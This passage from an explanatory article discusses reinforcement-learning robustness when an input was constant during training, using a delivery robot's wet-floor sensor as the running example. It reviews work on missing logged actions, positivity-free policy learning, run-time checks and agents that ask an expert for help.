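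These penalties have had mixed results in video games. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced DrAC, reports that training on altered images without the penalties could do drastically worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. The best kind of alteration also differed between games that look alike. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) lists results for ordinary PPO and for a version of DrAC that chooses the alteration automatically. On new levels of 16 games, this version scored higher than PPO in eight, lower in seven and the same in one. It scored 9.2 against PPO's 4.3 in Bigfish, but 30.0 against 36.1 in StarPilot. Several of the other differences are small enough to be noise.

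Bertoin and Rachelson's own method randomly swaps neighbouring features inside the network during training. It improved on PPO in 13 of the 16 games and lost about a tenth of the score in the other three. It too relies on an assumption, namely that a good action remains good when objects move slightly.

### When the log lacks some actions

If an input may matter, engineers can limit what the policy does where the data are missing. The best-developed methods deal with actions missing from an older system's log, which Sachdeva and colleagues study. The usual estimate of a new policy's return weights each recorded reward by π/π₀, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old system's. Actions that the old system never took contribute nothing, so the estimate is the same as if their reward were 0.

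Whether that is harmless depends on the scale of the rewards. If they run from 0 to 1, a missing action counts as the worst possible, and the learner tends to avoid it. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but a missing action now counts as perfect. In their experiments, this shift badly damaged the standard method. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Restricting the actions sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest. This removes the bias, but it also forbids a good action that the old system happened never to take. The system must also work out the old policy's probabilities for every new decision.
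- Extrapolating the reward fills in an estimate for each missing action. The estimate can be the lowest possible reward, which is cautious, or the prediction of a regression model. The remaining bias is the average error of these estimates, weighted by how often the new policy takes the missing actions.
- Restricting the policy caps the total probability that it puts on missing actions, but lets it take some.

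The cap on the new policy's probability of missing actions is easy to check. Over a long log, the average of the weights π/π₀ approaches the total probability that the new policy gives to supported actions. If the average is 0.94, the policy puts the other 6% on missing actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, missing actions can distort the estimated return by at most 0.06. In practice, the learner tries adding different constants to every recorded reward, which makes supported actions more attractive than missing ones.

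Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on image classification and on credit-card data, with up to about 80% of actions missing.

| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the actions | Poor on both datasets | Probably excluded the best actions |
| Assume the lowest reward | Usually better than restricting the actions | Too cautious |
| Predict the reward by regression | Better still | Much worse when the regression model lacked useful inputs |
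| Restrict the policy | Good on both datasets | Needs a suitable cap |

A doubly robust estimator, which combines regression with the weights π/π₀, also did well on both datasets but did worse in the same way when the regression was poor. With the policy restricted, the image classifier classified 88.4% of images correctly when 43% of actions were missing and 84.7% when 81% were missing. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policy, especially when engineers don't trust their regression model.

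The wet-floor sensor is harder to handle because the log contains no actions for a wet floor. Restricting the robot to supported actions leaves it with nothing to do, and rescaling the probabilities means dividing by zero. Assuming the lowest reward for unsupported actions makes all actions equally bad, and regression cannot estimate a slope to extrapolate. A cap still helps if the robot can choose its route, since it can then prefer dry corridors. If it has to cross the puddle, the engineers must specify its behaviour there themselves.

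### Changing the logged behaviour only a little

Positivity-free policy learning avoids missing actions by considering only policies that adjust the old behaviour. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the old policy gives a treatment with probability π(x) to a patient with characteristics x, and the new one gives it with probability

d(x) = δ(x)π(x) / [δ(x)π(x) + 1 − π(x)].

This multiplies the odds of treatment by δ(x), which the method learns for each kind of patient. If the original probability of treatment, π, is 0.2 and δ is 3, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the new probability, d, is 0.43. If π is 0 or 1, d is the same as π, whatever δ is. Evaluating the new policy therefore never requires outcomes that the data lack. The policies that Koo and colleagues study, such as cutting every exposure by a fifth, don't have this guarantee, because the reduced exposure may be one that nobody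 ever had.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients, half of whom had less than a 6% chance of treatment. Two of their own estimators did best, another varied widely, and three standard methods did worst. Their methods also did better on hospital records of diabetes patients, although the outcomes in that test were simulated.

*DOLCE* (2025) points out that this approach changes the question from finding the best policy to finding the best adjustment to existing practice, which may be far from the best policy. If doctors never gave a drug to one group, the method will never recommend it for them, even if it would help. The method also needs some logged behaviour to adjust, and the robot has none on wet floors.

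### Checking inputs while the robot works

For a constant input with its own column, a simple run-time check can flag any raw reading outside the range in the training log, with a small margin for jitter. A conditionally constant input needs a check on the combination, such as water in a corridor at night. The engineers should leave inputs they know to be irrelevant out of these checks. Otherwise, the site code will set off the alarm at every step outside building 1.

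After an alarm, the robot needs a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the training data. For water, the braking formula from the section on bounds can supply one. In that example, water cut the friction to a third, so a robot that normally drives at 4 metres per second can still stop in its usual distance at 4/√3, or about 2.3, metres per second. The engineers can cap the speed at that value whenever the sensor detects water, and keep sending the policy a reading of 0. The policy then never receives a sensor value it didn't train on, and the speed cap, which people can inspect, handles the water. The engineers still have to check the friction values and that the robot doesn't skid in turns.

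*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for agents that see through a camera. The original controller always stays active, and a small local expert corrects its actions only in kinds of situation that the system recognizes as problematic, so normal behaviour is unchanged. However, learning the correction requires experience of the problem, whereas the speed limit requires only physics.

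Letting the policy try again may not help. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, describes an agent that must name the animal in a picture and may guess until it is right. A policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture can be wrong forever, while random guessing eventually succeeds. Rahme argues that a policy should randomize more where it is less certain. That makes sense when a failed attempt does little harm, as when a robot is stuck at a door, but not when the first mistake may be a collision.

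### Asking for help

The robot can also hand control to a person. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved, and could ask the expert for an action at any step.

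Asking for help whenever the agent was uncertain about its action always beat playing without help, but the agent asked late, usually after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. A separate anomaly detector, trained on what the agent normally sees, did better. Asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the methods that used the agent's uncertainty. An agent that asks at a random 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once in any ten steps, so it often gets help before it has made a mistake.

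To find out why the agent asked so late, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the levels with moved coins to decide when to ask. The first, which received the raw image, asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second, which received only the agent's internal features, asked at 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were. The agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin, because the agent had never needed to detect it to get reward.

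Weight decay shrinks the first-layer weights on an input fixed at 0 during training, so a detector that uses only the network's internal state may fail to detect that the sensor has fired. The robot's engineers should therefore monitor the raw sensor.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, and let agents take back control as well as hand it over. They tested 23 methods and over 2,600 policies for deciding who acts. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. Programs trained with access to the test conditions did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they saw the raw observations. Measures of the agent's uncertainty beat the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19, so the detector's advantage in CoinRun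 doesn't hold generally.

These results are less discouraging for the robot than they look, because the engineers know from their audit that the wet-floor sensor was constant. They can set a threshold on its reading so that the robot asks for help as soon as it meets water. The coin's position, by contrast, has no column of its own, so a general detector has to find the anomaly in an image. For the robot, general detectors matter mainly for constants that the audit missed.

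Danesh and colleagues compare methods for requesting expert help before deployment. They train a weaker copy of the agent on only a few training tasks, have the finished agent act as the expert, and see which method works best for that pair. Methods chosen this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. However, all the experts were programs with a fixed penalty for each request, whereas people are slower and sometimes unavailable.

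*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists factors to weigh when deciding whether to hand over control, including delays, coordination overhead, whether the action is reversible and whether a person is available. The robot example from the section on bounds allows a rough calculation. One delivery in ten involves a wet floor, and the overall return without help is between 0.81 and 0.91. If wet deliveries with human help average 0.8 after subtracting the cost of the person's time, the overall return is 0.89. Asking for help therefore lowers the return by at most 0.02 and could raise it by as much as 0.08. If half the calls go unanswered and those deliveries fail, the return drops to 0.85, which is still above the worst case of 0.81 without help.

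### Choosing for the site code and the wet-floor sensor

The table shows how each choice affects the robot's probability of full speed at 4 metres of clearance, which should be 0.88 on an ordinary dry floor and 0.27 on a wet one. The site code results use the robot with u = b = 1, and the sensor results use the three copies tested earlier. The third column covers the case where building 2 has polished floors that no other input reveals.

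| Choice | Site code is only a label | Building 2 has polished floors | Sensor detects real water | Sensor gives a false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the response as trained | Too slow in building 0 (0.73), too fast in building 2 (0.95) | Faster than usual on a slippery floor (0.95) | Hardly slows down, or speeds up (0.85 to 0.91) | Almost no cost |
| Remove the input, fix it or penalize the response | No cost | Usual speed on a slippery floor (0.88) | Ignores the water (0.88) | No cost |
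| Limit the speed at new values | Slow deliveries in every new building | Slower deliveries, but can stop in time if the limit suits the floor | Slower deliveries | A needlessly slow delivery |
| Ask for help at new values | A needless call on every delivery outside building 1 | Repeated calls until someone checks the floor | A call on every wet delivery | A needless call |

For the sensor, the engineers should choose the speed limit, or a call for help if they doubt the friction values, because a false alarm causes a delay, while ignoring water can cause a collision. For the site code, they should have someone inspect the floors in each new building before the robot's first delivery there. If the floors are ordinary, they can fix the code at 1.
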